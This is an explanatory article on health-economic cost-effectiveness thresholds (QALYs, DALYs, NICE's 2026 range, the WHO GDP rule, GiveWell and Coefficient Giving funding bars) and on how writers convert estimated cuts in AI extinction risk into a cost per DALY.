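# QALY and DALY cost-effectiveness thresholds in comparisons with AI risk spending

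## QALYs, DALYs and the NICE threshold

Cost-effectiveness analysis ranks ways of spending money by their cost per unit of benefit. Health economists use it to compare treatments that compete for one budget, such as a cancer drug and a hip operation. Charities use it to choose between bed nets and vaccines. Some writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money does the most good, have applied the same calculation to AI safety research, which aims to stop advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. This raises the question of whether one scale can rank medical treatments, charity programmes and AI safety research together.

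The research is ranked by its effect on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Any one project can change that chance only slightly, so people measure the change in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Drugs and bed nets are ranked by the years of healthy life they add. Any common unit would have to be the healthy year, and health economists have two versions of it.

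### Two ways to count a healthy year

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is equivalent to one year of life in full health. Time in worse health is counted by multiplying the number of years by a quality weight. The weight is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and it can be negative for states that people consider worse than death. Most weights come from surveys. In one common method, the time trade-off, respondents say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with some condition, and an answer of eight gives the condition a weight of 0.8. If a patient can expect five years at a weight of 0.6 (3 QALYs), and a new drug would instead give them six years at 0.8 (4.8 QALYs), the drug gains 1.8 QALYs.

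A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, so health programmes try to avert DALYs, whereas they try to gain QALYs. The World Health Organization's *Disease burden, 2000–2021* defines the total as years of life lost to premature death plus years of healthy life lost to disability. The disability part is the time spent with a condition multiplied by a weight, which is 0 for full health and 1 for death. If someone lives for ten years with an illness of weight 0.2 and dies of it at 50, the years of illness account for 2 DALYs. The death adds about 39 more, because that is how many further years a 50-year-old is expected to live in the 2019 Global Burden of Disease study's standard life table, which is built from the lowest death rates observed in any large country. A programme that prevented the illness would therefore avert about 41 DALYs.

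Gaining a QALY is close to averting a DALY, but the two would be equal only if every disability weight were one minus the matching QALY weight (0.2 against 0.8, for example) and both calculations assumed the same remaining lifespan. QALY weights reflect how people value living in a given state, and they often differ between countries. DALYs use a single worldwide set of weights, which now comes mainly from asking people which of two described persons is healthier. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Using QALYs versus DALYs to measure cost-effectiveness*, found eleven published analyses that reported both units. Four of the interventions saved money. The other seven analyses yielded eleven pairs of ratios, which differed by 6 to 122 percent, mostly because of the weights. The largest relative gap was for low-cost surgical mesh for hernias in Uganda, which was inexpensive in either unit,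 at about $8 per QALY and $17 per DALY. In ten of the eleven pairs, the choice of unit did not change whether the intervention was judged cost-effective. The exception was eye screening and laser treatment for diabetics in Malawi, at $400 per QALY and $766 per DALY.

Discounting can make a larger difference. Analysts usually count a healthy year in the future for less than a healthy year now, and most of the studies that Feng and colleagues collected discounted QALYs and DALYs at 3 percent a year. But in 2010 the Global Burden of Disease study dropped both discounting and an older rule that gave extra weight to young adults, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*. At 3 percent, the 39 years lost in the example above shrink to about 23. Comparing undiscounted DALYs with discounted QALYs can therefore introduce an error of about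 40 percent from discounting alone.

### What a threshold stands for

The cost-effectiveness ratio is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra health it brings, compared with the next best option. If the drug that gains 1.8 QALYs costs £27,000 more than current care, its ratio is £15,000 per QALY. To decide whether to fund an option, a decision-maker needs a threshold, the highest cost per QALY or DALY that it will normally accept. For poorer countries, the familiar benchmarks are the WHO's multiples of GDP and the charity evaluator GiveWell's funding bar. People use "threshold" for two different quantities, and much of the argument about thresholds comes from confusing them.

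A cost-effectiveness threshold can represent opportunity cost, the health that the same money would have produced in its next best use. A health service with a fixed budget that buys a new drug has to do less of something else. If that other care would have produced a QALY for every £15,000 spent, then paying more than £15,000 per QALY for the drug reduces the total health of patients, however much those who take the drug benefit. This threshold is a property of the health service that researchers can in principle measure.

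The other is willingness to pay, which is what people would give up for a gain in health or safety, as shown by surveys or behaviour. Its best-known form is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is £2 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life. British officials call their version the value of a prevented fatality, and *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* lists two companion measures, a value per life year and a willingness to pay per QALY.

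The British government uses both kinds of number. The Treasury's Green Book, a manual for appraising public spending, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, the Treasury minister Livermore told Parliament (*Cost Benefit Analysis*, 2025). The health department uses that figure to compare policy options, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025). The department's impact assessments also use £15,000 per QALY for the health lost when extra costs displace other National Health Service (NHS) care. The two figures are compatible, since people may value a healthy year at £70,000 while the NHS can produce one for £15,000. That would be a reason to give the NHS more money, but not for the NHS to pay £70,000 per QALY out of its existing budget, because each QALY bought at that price would deprive other patients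 of more than four.

### NICE's range and its rise in 2026

The most widely quoted threshold is from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which treatments to fund. For two decades its published range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. NICE (2025) explains that a medicine should typically add one year of perfect health, or the equivalent, for no more than that amount above the cost of current care.

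The range was based on judgement rather than measurement. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026), in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, trace it to deliberations in NICE's early years, when nobody had yet estimated what the NHS gave up to pay for new treatments. The industry's trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), gives a similar history in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics*, which says the range approximated what NICE's committees were already accepting. NICE's manual therefore defines the threshold as an opportunity cost even though the number was originally a description of past decisions.

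For medicines that treat ultra-rare diseases, NICE applies a threshold higher than its usual range, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, on the grounds that such medicines are hard to develop and to test in very small groups of patients. It makes smaller allowances for severe diseases and for some cures.

On 1 December 2025 the government announced that the standard range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000. The rise was part of a trade deal in which the United States agreed to charge no tariffs on British medicines for three years. The existing rules did not let ministers order NICE to adopt a threshold, so they gave themselves that power. They consulted for five weeks and received 203 responses, of which 76 percent opposed releasing NICE from its duty to consult on changes that follow from a ministerial order. Many respondents objected to the power itself as political interference. In the UK government's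 *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), ministers replied that the threshold is a matter of public policy, because it settles how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, and that NICE keeps control of its other methods. The new range took effect in April 2026 for medicines and other technologies in NICE's standard appraisals.

NICE expects the higher threshold to allow three to five more medicines a year, on top of the roughly 70 it already recommends. The Office of Health Economics, a research body with funding from the pharmaceutical industry, welcomed a formal way of changing the threshold, but asked in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* whether any evidence supported the new figures. NICE is also adopting a new set of quality-of-life weights, which critics of the deal expect to credit new medicines with more QALYs for the same benefit. If they are right, the two changes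 together are equivalent to raising the threshold by more than £5,000 per QALY.

### What the health service gives up

The main attempt to measure the opportunity cost is a University of York study by Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) on how to estimate NICE's threshold. It compared different parts of England rather than tracking which services close when NICE approves a drug. England then had 152 primary care trusts, local bodies that controlled nearly all NHS spending, and the accounts divided each trust's spending among 23 disease areas. The team estimated how a change in a trust's total budget altered its spending in each disease area, and how deaths in 11 of those areas responded. Sicker places tend to get more money, which can make spending look ineffective, so the team relied on differences in spending predicted by social and economic variables that, they argued, affected deaths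 only through spending.

To convert deaths averted into QALYs, the team assumed that a person whose death the NHS averts returns to the normal risk of dying for their age and sex, which gives about 4.5 extra years per death averted. They also assumed that spending reduces the burden of non-fatal illness in the same proportion as it reduces the burden of early death. For the 12 areas without usable death figures, they applied the average proportion from the other areas.

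The estimate was £12,936 per QALY, based on 2008 spending and deaths in 2008–10. The team estimated an 89 percent chance that the true figure was below £20,000 and a 97 percent chance that it was below £30,000. They thought £12,936 was more likely to be too high than too low, partly because their model counted health effects for only one year and so missed most of the benefit of prevention.

A drug that costs £60,000 more than current care and adds 2 QALYs has a ratio of £30,000 per QALY, which meets the upper end of NICE's old range. But at the York estimate, taking £60,000 from the rest of the NHS displaces about 4.6 QALYs, so the net effect is a loss of 2.6 QALYs. Claxton and colleagues did the same calculation for ranibizumab, an eye drug, when used for a complication of diabetes. At its original price, it would have cost the NHS up to £80 million a year and displaced 6,184 QALYs, some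 of them through 411 additional deaths. Lost quality of life during illness accounted for 4,987 of those QALYs, so four fifths of the estimated harm rested on the assumption that spending relieves illness in proportion to its effect on deaths. The team had no data to test that assumption directly.

Critics have focused on the conversion into QALYs. In *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, Zamora and Towse (2023) mostly don't dispute the statistics on deaths, but they point out that the 89 percent covers only statistical error in the estimated effects on deaths, not uncertainty about the conversion. They doubt that the NHS, which routinely measures deaths but not quality of life, is as good at improving quality of life as at preventing deaths. They also think that people saved from dying of a disease will, on average, live shorter lives and in worse health than the general population.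 The table applies some of their alternative assumptions to the £60,000 drug.

| Cost per QALY at the margin | Assumption | QALYs displaced by £60,000 | Net effect of a drug that adds 2 QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | York central estimate | 4.6 | −2.6 |
| £18,317 | No scaling-up of spending that the separate equations failed to account for | 3.3 | −1.3 |
| £22,497 | Spending half as effective on quality of life as on deaths (applied to a later York estimate of £14,410) | 2.7 | −0.7 |
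| £29,314 | Each averted death adds 2 years of life, not 4.5 | 2.0 | about zero |

In the last row, the drug still only breaks even. Zamora and Towse note that their adjustments can be combined, which would raise the figure above £30,000, though they do not claim that any one of them is right. They disclosed funding from the ABPI, and several of the York team had declared consultancy work for drug companies.

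Later studies with newer data also put the cost of a QALY well below £20,000, and Vallejo-Torres and colleagues describe a remarkable convergence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the later studies that Zamora and Towse examined reuse the York method for converting deaths to QALYs, so an error in that step would bias them all in the same direction. A figure under £20,000 still looks more likely than one inside NICE's range, but nobody has measured the largest component of that figure.

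Inflation since 2008 does not settle whether the NICE threshold should rise. Industry has argued that a range fixed for twenty years should rise with prices. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reply that opportunity cost does not simply follow prices, because it depends on what the NHS would cut and how productive that activity is. Claxton and colleagues tested only one interval, from 2007 to 2008, when NHS spending rose 6 percent and the estimated cost of a QALY fell 5 percent.

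The ABPI's case for the higher range is compatible with the York figure, because the ABPI argues that the opportunity cost falls outside the NHS. It says that the government has promised not to cut funding for other NHS services and that the money would not have existed without the trade deal, so no other patient loses care. It also expects higher prices to bring investment, clinical trials and earlier launches. It counts 46 medicines that companies delayed, sold only privately or did not launch in Britain in the previous year. If the money is new, the argument has force for the NHS, but the money still has to come from taxpayers or other public services.

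### The projection of 229,000 deaths

*Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, an analysis by Cross, Claxton and Hill published in the BMJ in July 2026, projected 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. How to interpret that figure also depends on whether the money is new. The projection covers the whole deal, and the higher NICE range is only one part of it. The deal also cuts the rebate that companies pay the NHS from 23 percent in 2025 to 14.5 percent, and commits the government to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3 to at least 0.6 percent of GDP by 2036.

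Cross and colleagues assumed that the government meets those targets and that GDP grows 1.5 percent a year, in which case the extra cost to the English NHS reaches £8.8 billion a year in 2036 and totals £44.7 billion. They converted this cost into deaths using estimates from the same line of research as the £12,936 figure. They also give a cost of £153,000 per death averted. However, dividing £44.7 billion by £153,000 gives about 292,000 deaths, which is close to their separate total of 291,000 that includes the knock-on effects on social care.

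The projection holds only if the NHS receives no extra funding to cover the cost, a condition the BMJ Group included in its summary of the paper. The two sides disagree about whether it will receive any. The ABPI cites an assurance the health secretary gave on national radio. Cross and colleagues answer that the NHS must pay out of allocations the government had made six months before the deal. The health department has written an impact assessment but had not published it when the paper appeared.

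A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, disputes the projection on other grounds. The estimate assumes that the NHS gives up activity of average historical productivity, but with years of warning it might cut its least valuable services first. The projection also counts no health benefit from the medicines and omits the steep fall in their prices once patents expire. Without the deal, Britain might have faced tariffs and later drug launches, so keeping the old arrangements may not have been possible.

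The reply then applies the method to doctors' pay. Resident doctors in England won rises averaging 35.2 percent over four years, and the same arithmetic converts the unfunded part into roughly 110,000 to 130,000 deaths by 2036. This is meant to make the method look absurd, but a health economist could accept the result, since an unfunded pay rise does take money from other care. The objection about benefits is harder to answer. Medicines that NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 produced 3.75 million healthy years and displaced an estimated 5 million, so the net loss was a quarter of the gross loss. If the new spending did as well, the deal's net harm would be far smaller than the headline figure. Cross and colleagues expect it to do worse, because NICE already approves more than 90 percent of the medicines it evaluates and much of the money would go on higher prices for drugs that the NHS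 would have bought anyway. The net harm therefore depends on how the money is split between higher prices and additional medicines, and both papers call on the department to publish its assessment.

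## Benchmarks for poorer countries: WHO multiples of GDP and GiveWell's bar

In 2019 the United Kingdom spent about $4,300 per person on health care and Uganda spent $32 (Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues, 2023, *Determining the efficiency path to universal health coverage*). A Ugandan health minister can't pay anything close to NICE's prices. The usual benchmark for poorer countries is a multiple of GDP per capita, the country's yearly output per person. A programme is "highly cost-effective" if it averts a DALY for less than GDP per capita, and "cost-effective" if it averts one for less than three times that amount. Uganda's GDP per capita was $799, so its two limits were $799 and about $2,400 per DALY averted.

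### The WHO rule and its critics

The rule is usually credited to WHO-CHOICE, a World Health Organization project that compares the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, but the numbers come from the 2001 report of WHO's Commission on Macroeconomics and Health. Bertram, Lauer and colleagues (2016), in *Cost–effectiveness thresholds*, explain that the commission estimated the economic value of a year of healthy life and thought it reasonable to spend up to that amount to gain one. This willingness-to-pay argument gives results comparable to the value of a statistical life. Chi, Blecher and colleagues (2020), in *What next after GDP-based cost-effectiveness thresholds?*, add that the commission wanted to make the case for spending on health rather than on other sectors. It did not intend the figures for choosing between treatments within a fixed health budget, where opportunity cost is what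 matters.

The best-known critique of the GDP rule is *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* (Marseille, Larson and colleagues, 2014), which uses Zambia as an example. In international dollars (I$), which adjust for local prices, averting a DALY there cost I$29 with bed nets and I$963 with HIV treatment. Both counted as highly cost-effective under the rule because they cost less than GDP per capita, which was about I$1,684. But I$1 million would avert about 34,500 DALYs if spent on nets and about 1,040 if spent on HIV treatment, a 33-fold difference that the rule doesn't show.

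Marseille and colleagues also argue that almost any intervention that works will pass. They consider a clean-water programme in Kenya that costs I$37 a year per household. If it prevents 20 percent of deaths from diarrhoea, it averts a DALY for about I$600, against a limit of I$5,211. It would still pass if it prevented only 5 percent, an effect probably too small for even a large trial to detect. The rule also doesn't account for budgets. A drug that gave each person an extra year of life at a cost equal to GDP per capita would count as highly cost-effective, but buying it for the whole population would use up the country's entire GDP. Bertram and colleagues, who work for WHO, give a real example from Peru, where the breast cancer drug trastuzumab met the three-times limit but supplying it would have cost more than the country's whole budget for breast cancer treatment.

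WHO's own economists no longer use the rule. Bertram and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a fixed threshold should never be the only criterion for a decision, and that WHO-CHOICE had never recommended using one that way. The confusion is understandable, because WHO-CHOICE authors had earlier described anything above three times GDP per capita as not cost-effective. A later update, *Methods for the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Interventions for Priority Setting* (Bertram, Lauer and colleagues, 2021), recommends against thresholds as a decision rule. WHO-CHOICE now ranks programmes by cost per healthy year without labelling any of them cost-effective. Bertram, Lauer and colleagues note that these are their own views and not necessarily WHO policy.

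Most researchers have nonetheless kept using multiples of GDP as thresholds. *The Use of Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds for Evaluating Health Interventions*, a review of studies in low- and middle-income countries from 2015 to 2020, found that 84.3 percent relied on them. An earlier review found a share of 66 percent for 2000 to 2015.

### What a poor country's health system gives up

Woods, Revill and colleagues (2016), in *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds*, made the first estimates of opportunity cost for a wide range of poorer countries. They had no local data on how spending affects health, so they scaled the York estimate for the NHS, about £13,000 per QALY, by income. The elasticity they used, meaning the percentage by which the threshold changes when income changes by 1 percent, came from studies of how the value of a statistical life varies between countries.

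Malawi, then the poorest country in their data, had a GDP per capita of $226. Adjusted for local prices, that was about 2 percent of the British figure. If the elasticity is 1, Malawi's threshold is also about 2 percent of Britain's, or $116 per QALY at market exchange rates. If it is 2, the threshold is 2 percent of 2 percent of Britain's, or $3. Under the WHO rule, the threshold would have been $226 or $678. The forty-fold range between $3 and $116 comes entirely from uncertainty about the elasticity, and any error in the York figure would shift both ends.

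The method also assumes that every country underfunds health care to the same degree, relative to what its people would pay. Woods and colleagues doubt this. Poor countries struggle to collect taxes, which keeps health budgets small and would lower the true threshold, while foreign aid has the opposite effect. They cite a separate study of Malawi's essential health services that suggested a threshold of no more than $150.

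Pichon-Riviere and colleagues set thresholds without the York figure, by calculating what a country can pay for new treatments if its health spending and life expectancy keep growing at the usual rate for its income group. In the typical low-income country in the 2010s, health spending per person rose 2.8 percent each year and life expectancy rose 0.44 years. Uganda spends $32 per person on health, so a 2.8 percent rise is about $0.90 a year. Over a life of about 64 years, that adds up to $57 for 0.44 extra years of life, or about $130 per extra year. After an adjustment for time spent in poor health, their threshold for Uganda is $139 per QALY, or 17 percent of GDP per capita, with a range of $44 to $219.

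This calculation does not show that health spending caused the longer lives. Better schooling, housing and nutrition also help, and if they produced much of the gain, a year of life gained through health care costs more than $139. The threshold also depends heavily on how much a country aims to raise health spending. India's is $487 if it follows the typical path for its income group, but $2,534 if it aims to raise health spending from 3 to 5 percent of GDP within five years. *Updated Cost-Effectiveness Threshold Estimates For 174 Countries Based On Projected Growth* (Pichon-Riviere, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) added forecasts of economic growth, and most countries' thresholds were still below one times GDP per capita.

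Chi and colleagues suggest half of GDP per capita as a stopgap threshold for countries without their own estimate. Even that looks too high for the poorest countries, since the median in Pichon-Riviere and colleagues' low-income group is 24 percent of GDP per capita. The exact figures are weakly supported, but both methods imply that a programme in Malawi or Uganda can pass the WHO rule and still displace more health than it produces.

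### GiveWell's bar

A donor can look for the cheapest healthy years in any country, unlike a health ministry, which has to choose among programmes for its own population. GiveWell compares programmes on a scale that covers both health and income, where one unit is the benefit of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell (2025) assigns 2.3 units to averting a year of healthy life lost to disability. It values averting a death at 84 units for a newborn, 127 for a one-year-old, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a 40-year-old.

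GiveWell then compares every programme with a benchmark, the value of giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day. GiveWell (2026) puts this at about 0.003 units per dollar, or about $333 per unit. Until November 2025, GiveWell described the benchmark as "cash", meaning the main programme of the charity GiveDirectly. It changed the definition after new research suggested that the programme was three to four times better than GiveWell had thought, but the benchmark's value stayed about the same. GiveWell sets its funding bar as a multiple of the benchmark, and lowered that multiple from 8 to 6 in 2026.

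A programme at the bar therefore produces 6 × 0.003 = 0.018 units per dollar, or one unit for about $56. If it has no other benefits, it can spend:

- 2.3 × $56, or roughly $130, per year of disability averted
- 127 × $56, or roughly $7,000, per death of a one-year-old averted

At the old bar of 8, the same calculations give about $96 and $5,300. Because 0.003 is a rounded number, the $130 could be from $110 to $150. GiveWell also counts other benefits, such as the higher income that healthier children earn as adults, so a programme that meets the bar may cost more than $7,000 per death averted.

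The cost per DALY implied by the $7,000 depends on how many years a child's death counts for. GiveWell's weights equate the death of a one-year-old with 55 years of disability (127 divided by 2.3), which gives the same $130 per year. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the Global Burden of Disease study counts at least 84 years for any death before the age of five. By that count, the cost is about $84 per DALY.

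In early 2019 GiveWell based its weights on the values of its staff, who gave 48 units to averting a child's death and 85 to averting an adult's. It then paid for a survey of about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. Respondents put more weight than the staff did on averting deaths relative to raising incomes, and they valued young children's lives well above adults'. In response, GiveWell gave 100 units to averting either death. To vary the weights by age, it combined a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors (60 percent) with years of life lost (30 percent) and the views of one staff member (10 percent). GiveWell calculated the 2.3 by dividing the value of averting a death at each age from 10 upwards by the years of life remaining, then averaging the results.

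GiveWell says it remains "unsatisfied" with this approach, which it calls ad hoc and not grounded in a clear rationale. The choice of weights affects which programmes it funds. In GiveWell's example, doubling the value of extra consumption would raise a typical life-saving programme from 10 to 12 times the benchmark and an income-raising programme from 6 to 12 times. The two would become equally cost-effective without any new evidence about either. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and does not make grants based on them alone.

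### Coefficient Giving's bar

Coefficient Giving funds both global health and work on the risks of advanced AI. In its health work, "1x" means the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1 percent rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone who earns $500. Since 2021 it has valued a healthy year at $100,000 in these units, up from $50,000. A grant that adds a healthy year for every $100 spent therefore has a return of 1,000x.

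In July 2026 Coefficient lowered its bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, which raised the most it will pay for a healthy year from $50 to $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Coefficient estimates that 1,000x is equivalent to about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, which is below GiveWell's bar of 6. By that estimate Coefficient has the lower bar, although its limit of $100 per healthy year looks stricter than GiveWell's $130.

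Coefficient gives health 25 percent more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, but the more important difference is in how the two funders estimate outcomes. *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) describes how the two organisations analysed samples of each other's grants in 2025. Coefficient's estimates were on average 1.11 times as favourable as GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but roughly three times as favourable for Coefficient's own grants, many of which pay for research or for attempts to change policy.

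Coefficient can't say exactly why, partly because different researchers looked at different grants, but GiveWell tends to be more sceptical about how often policy work succeeds and how long its effects last. Coefficient gave equal weight to both teams' views and chose a conversion factor of 1.6, which it calls a "fudge factor". A health programme that costs $160 per healthy year by GiveWell's estimate therefore ranks equally with one that costs $100 by Coefficient's. GiveWell's bar of $130 is about $80 on Coefficient's scale, which makes it the stricter of the two.

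The previous factor, from a similar exercise in 2022, was 1.18. The change to 1.6, together with a new estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health, raised Coefficient's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's programmes by 44 percent, although the programmes had not changed. For research and policy grants, a single factor leaves out most of the disagreement, because a grant that costs $100 per healthy year by Coefficient's estimate might cost about $300 by GiveWell's. AI safety spending also goes largely to research and policy. Coefficient and GiveWell have similar methods and a shared history, so estimates by people with less in common could easily differ by more than a factor of three.

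### Why the bars move and why they are so low

A donor that funds the best opportunities first has to accept worse ones as its budget grows. GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything above it, so it lowers the bar when it expects more. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that lowering the bar from 8 to 6 may allow about $90 million of extra grants this year.

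In Open Philanthropy's 2021 model of GiveWell's opportunities, doubling the money available makes the last dollar 23 percent less cost-effective. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. If the 2026 total is about $1 billion, the model predicts that the bar will fall from 8 to about 5.8, close to the actual bar. The match is partly luck, since the model concerns long-run funding and GiveWell, whose research team has doubled in two years, has also been finding new opportunities.

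Coefficient lowered its bar mainly because it expects much more money for global health, both from its main funder, Good Ventures, and from other donors. Its views on AI played a smaller part. If later donors will fund the same kinds of programmes, the cheapest opportunities will run out, so it makes sense to spend more now. Coefficient warns that much of the expected money depends on volatile assets and may never arrive. The amount it would pay for a healthy year doubled in seven months, even though bed nets and vaccines worked as well as before. Any comparison of AI safety with a donor's bar therefore needs to specify the donor and the month.

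| Benchmark | Highest cost per healthy year |
|---|---|
| NICE's standard range from April 2026 | £25,000–£35,000 per QALY |
| WHO rule for Uganda (2019 GDP) | $799 or about $2,400 per DALY |
| Pichon-Riviere and colleagues' estimate for Uganda | $139 per QALY |
| GiveWell's bar in 2026 | about $130 |
| Coefficient Giving's bar from July 2026 | $100 |

The donors' bars are far below NICE's range mainly because donors can spend where improving health costs least. The NHS must treat patients in England and already provides the cheapest care, such as childhood vaccines. GiveWell can pay for vaccines and bed nets in places where children still go without them. GiveWell's bar is close to the estimate for Uganda's own health system, but both numbers are too rough to conclude much from this.

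Coefficient values a healthy year at $100,000, close to the British Treasury's £70,000. Its bar is low because it represents opportunity cost, so the low bars do not mean that donors value health less than governments do.

There is also a limit to how low the bar could go for a donor with billions to spend. In 2021 Open Philanthropy estimated that preventing all of the roughly five million annual deaths of children under five would cost $20 billion to $35 billion a year, if GiveWell's cost per life saved stayed the same at any scale. Anything ten times as cost-effective that could absorb more than $3 billion a year would have to do as much good as preventing all of those deaths.

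A project that averted a DALY for $10,000 would be well inside NICE's range, and by Coefficient's valuation it would be worth ten times its cost. Coefficient would still turn it down, because it could buy 100 healthy years elsewhere with the same money.

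## Converting a cut in AI risk into a cost per DALY

AI safety grants don't come with a count of healthy years gained, so anyone who wants to hold them to these benchmarks has to calculate one. The usual method multiplies the cut in the chance of extinction by the healthy years that extinction would destroy:

cost per DALY = money spent ÷ (cut in the probability of extinction × people counted × healthy years each would lose)

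Suppose we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. If each would otherwise have 40 more healthy years, extinction would destroy 320 billion healthy years. Cutting extinction risk by one basis point (one in 10,000) would save 800,000 lives on average and avert 32 million DALYs. If that cut costs $1 billion, it works out to about $31 per DALY, or $1,250 per life.

The 800,000 lives saved is an expected value. The billion dollars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference. The 40 years is a round number, but using 32 or 50 would only change the cost per DALY to $39 or $25. The formula also treats extinction as imminent. A catastrophe several decades away would take fewer years from people alive today, which would raise the cost per DALY.

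### The break-even test

The same formula shows how much a project must cut extinction risk to meet a given benchmark. At Coefficient Giving's bar of $100 per healthy year, a $1 billion project must avert 10 million DALYs. That is 1/32,000 of the 320 billion at stake, so the project must cut extinction risk by about 0.3 basis points. At the lower end of NICE's range, £25,000 or roughly $33,000 at $1.33 to the pound, it must avert about 30,000 DALYs, which requires a cut of about 0.001 basis points. A ten-cent move in the exchange rate changes this last figure by less than a tenth.

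A $1 billion project that cuts the risk by 0.01 basis points, or one in a million, would avert 320,000 DALYs at about $3,100 each. That is less than a tenth of what NICE will pay for a healthy year, but 31 times what Coefficient will pay.

### Where estimates of basis points come from

The cost per DALY now depends on how many basis points of extinction risk $1 billion would remove. Researchers can't measure this in a trial, so the available figures are opinions or models built from opinions.

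Many of the figures in circulation come from one discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* (2021), a user named Linch asked how much the movement should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Linch was comfortable with $100 million, leaned against $1 billion and opposed anything far above $10 billion. Linch got the $100 million figure by working backwards from a project that people had recently become willing to fund. Linch later called the numbers "very not robust" and worried about others basing large decisions on them.

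SoGive, a charity evaluator, collected these answers and others in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*. The median answers were $100 million per basis point at the low end, $1 billion in the middle and $5.17 billion at the high end. SoGive tentatively adopted the middle figure as its threshold, but noted that outside evaluators have no clearly reliable way to estimate how much a project has reduced risk.

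Most of these answers are amounts people would be willing to pay, so they are thresholds, like NICE's. Dividing one of these amounts by 32 million DALYs doesn't show what AI safety work achieves. Linch's definition of existential risk also covers disasters that leave people alive but destroy more than half of humanity's potential, so part of each basis point of risk reduction may save no lives.

One estimate in the discussion is circular if people use it to compare AI safety with health charities. William Kiely started from another writer's opinion that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. At $4,250 per child's life saved, that implies $34 million to $340 million per basis point. Kiely labelled this a "wrong method" when he posted it, but SoGive's table includes the result. Converting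 it back into a cost per life just returns his starting assumption that AI safety is 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health.

Another participant derived $20 billion per basis point from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Others pointed out that she had been discussing faster responses to new pathogens, which she regarded as a conservative lower bound on what such money could do. They added that she expected AI work to be more cost-effective.

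Headcount models are used to estimate how much a given number of researchers would reduce risk. A reply to Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, describes one that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism built. They assumed that 10,000 researchers working for ten years, at £50,000 each per year, would cut existential risk by one percentage point. That comes to £5 billion for 100 basis points, or £50 million per basis point. One of the model's builders wrote in the same reply that the cost should be at least 10 to 100 times higher, because researchers cost more than £50,000 a year and the model set the risk of catastrophe too high.

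In any headcount model, the cost per DALY depends mostly on how much total risk a larger field could remove. If expanding AI safety from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and every recruit contributes equally, each recruit removes about 0.1 basis points. At $2 million per career, removing a basis point costs about $20 million and averting a DALY costs about 60 cents. If the larger field would remove only a tenth of a percentage point, averting a DALY costs about $60. We can't tell from headcounts which assumption is closer to the truth.

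Lewis's own estimate is much less favourable. He asked whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile if only people already alive matter. He counted 7.6 billion people with 32.5 years left each, and assumed a 1 percent risk of extinction this century from all causes. He supposed, based on a paper on biological risks, that spending $1 billion every year for a century would cut that risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. That is one basis point for $100 billion, or 0.01 basis points per $1 billion, the same rate as the project in the break-even example.

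Lewis reported a mean cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. His average benefit of about 330,000 life-years per billion dollars works out to only $3,000 per life-year. The figures probably differ because he averaged the cost ratio across simulations, which gives a lot of weight to runs where the money achieved little. For a donor who cares about expected benefit, $3,000 is the better figure. Both figures support his conclusion that the spending compares well with health care in rich countries and badly with the best global health programmes.

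Another reply to Lewis assumed a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that an extra $1 billion of safety research would cut this to 9.9 percent. That is a reduction of ten basis points, at a cost of $125 per life. The forecaster Eli Lifland later gave a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential and other global catastrophic risks, equivalent to a reduction of between one and ten basis points per $1 billion.

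The reply's estimate is 1,000 times as favourable as Lewis's central assumption. A factor of 10 comes from its higher estimate of the danger, and a factor of 100 comes from the price of cutting the danger by a hundredth, which is $1 billion in the reply and $100 billion in Lewis's model. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree by a factor of 100 about the cost per DALY.

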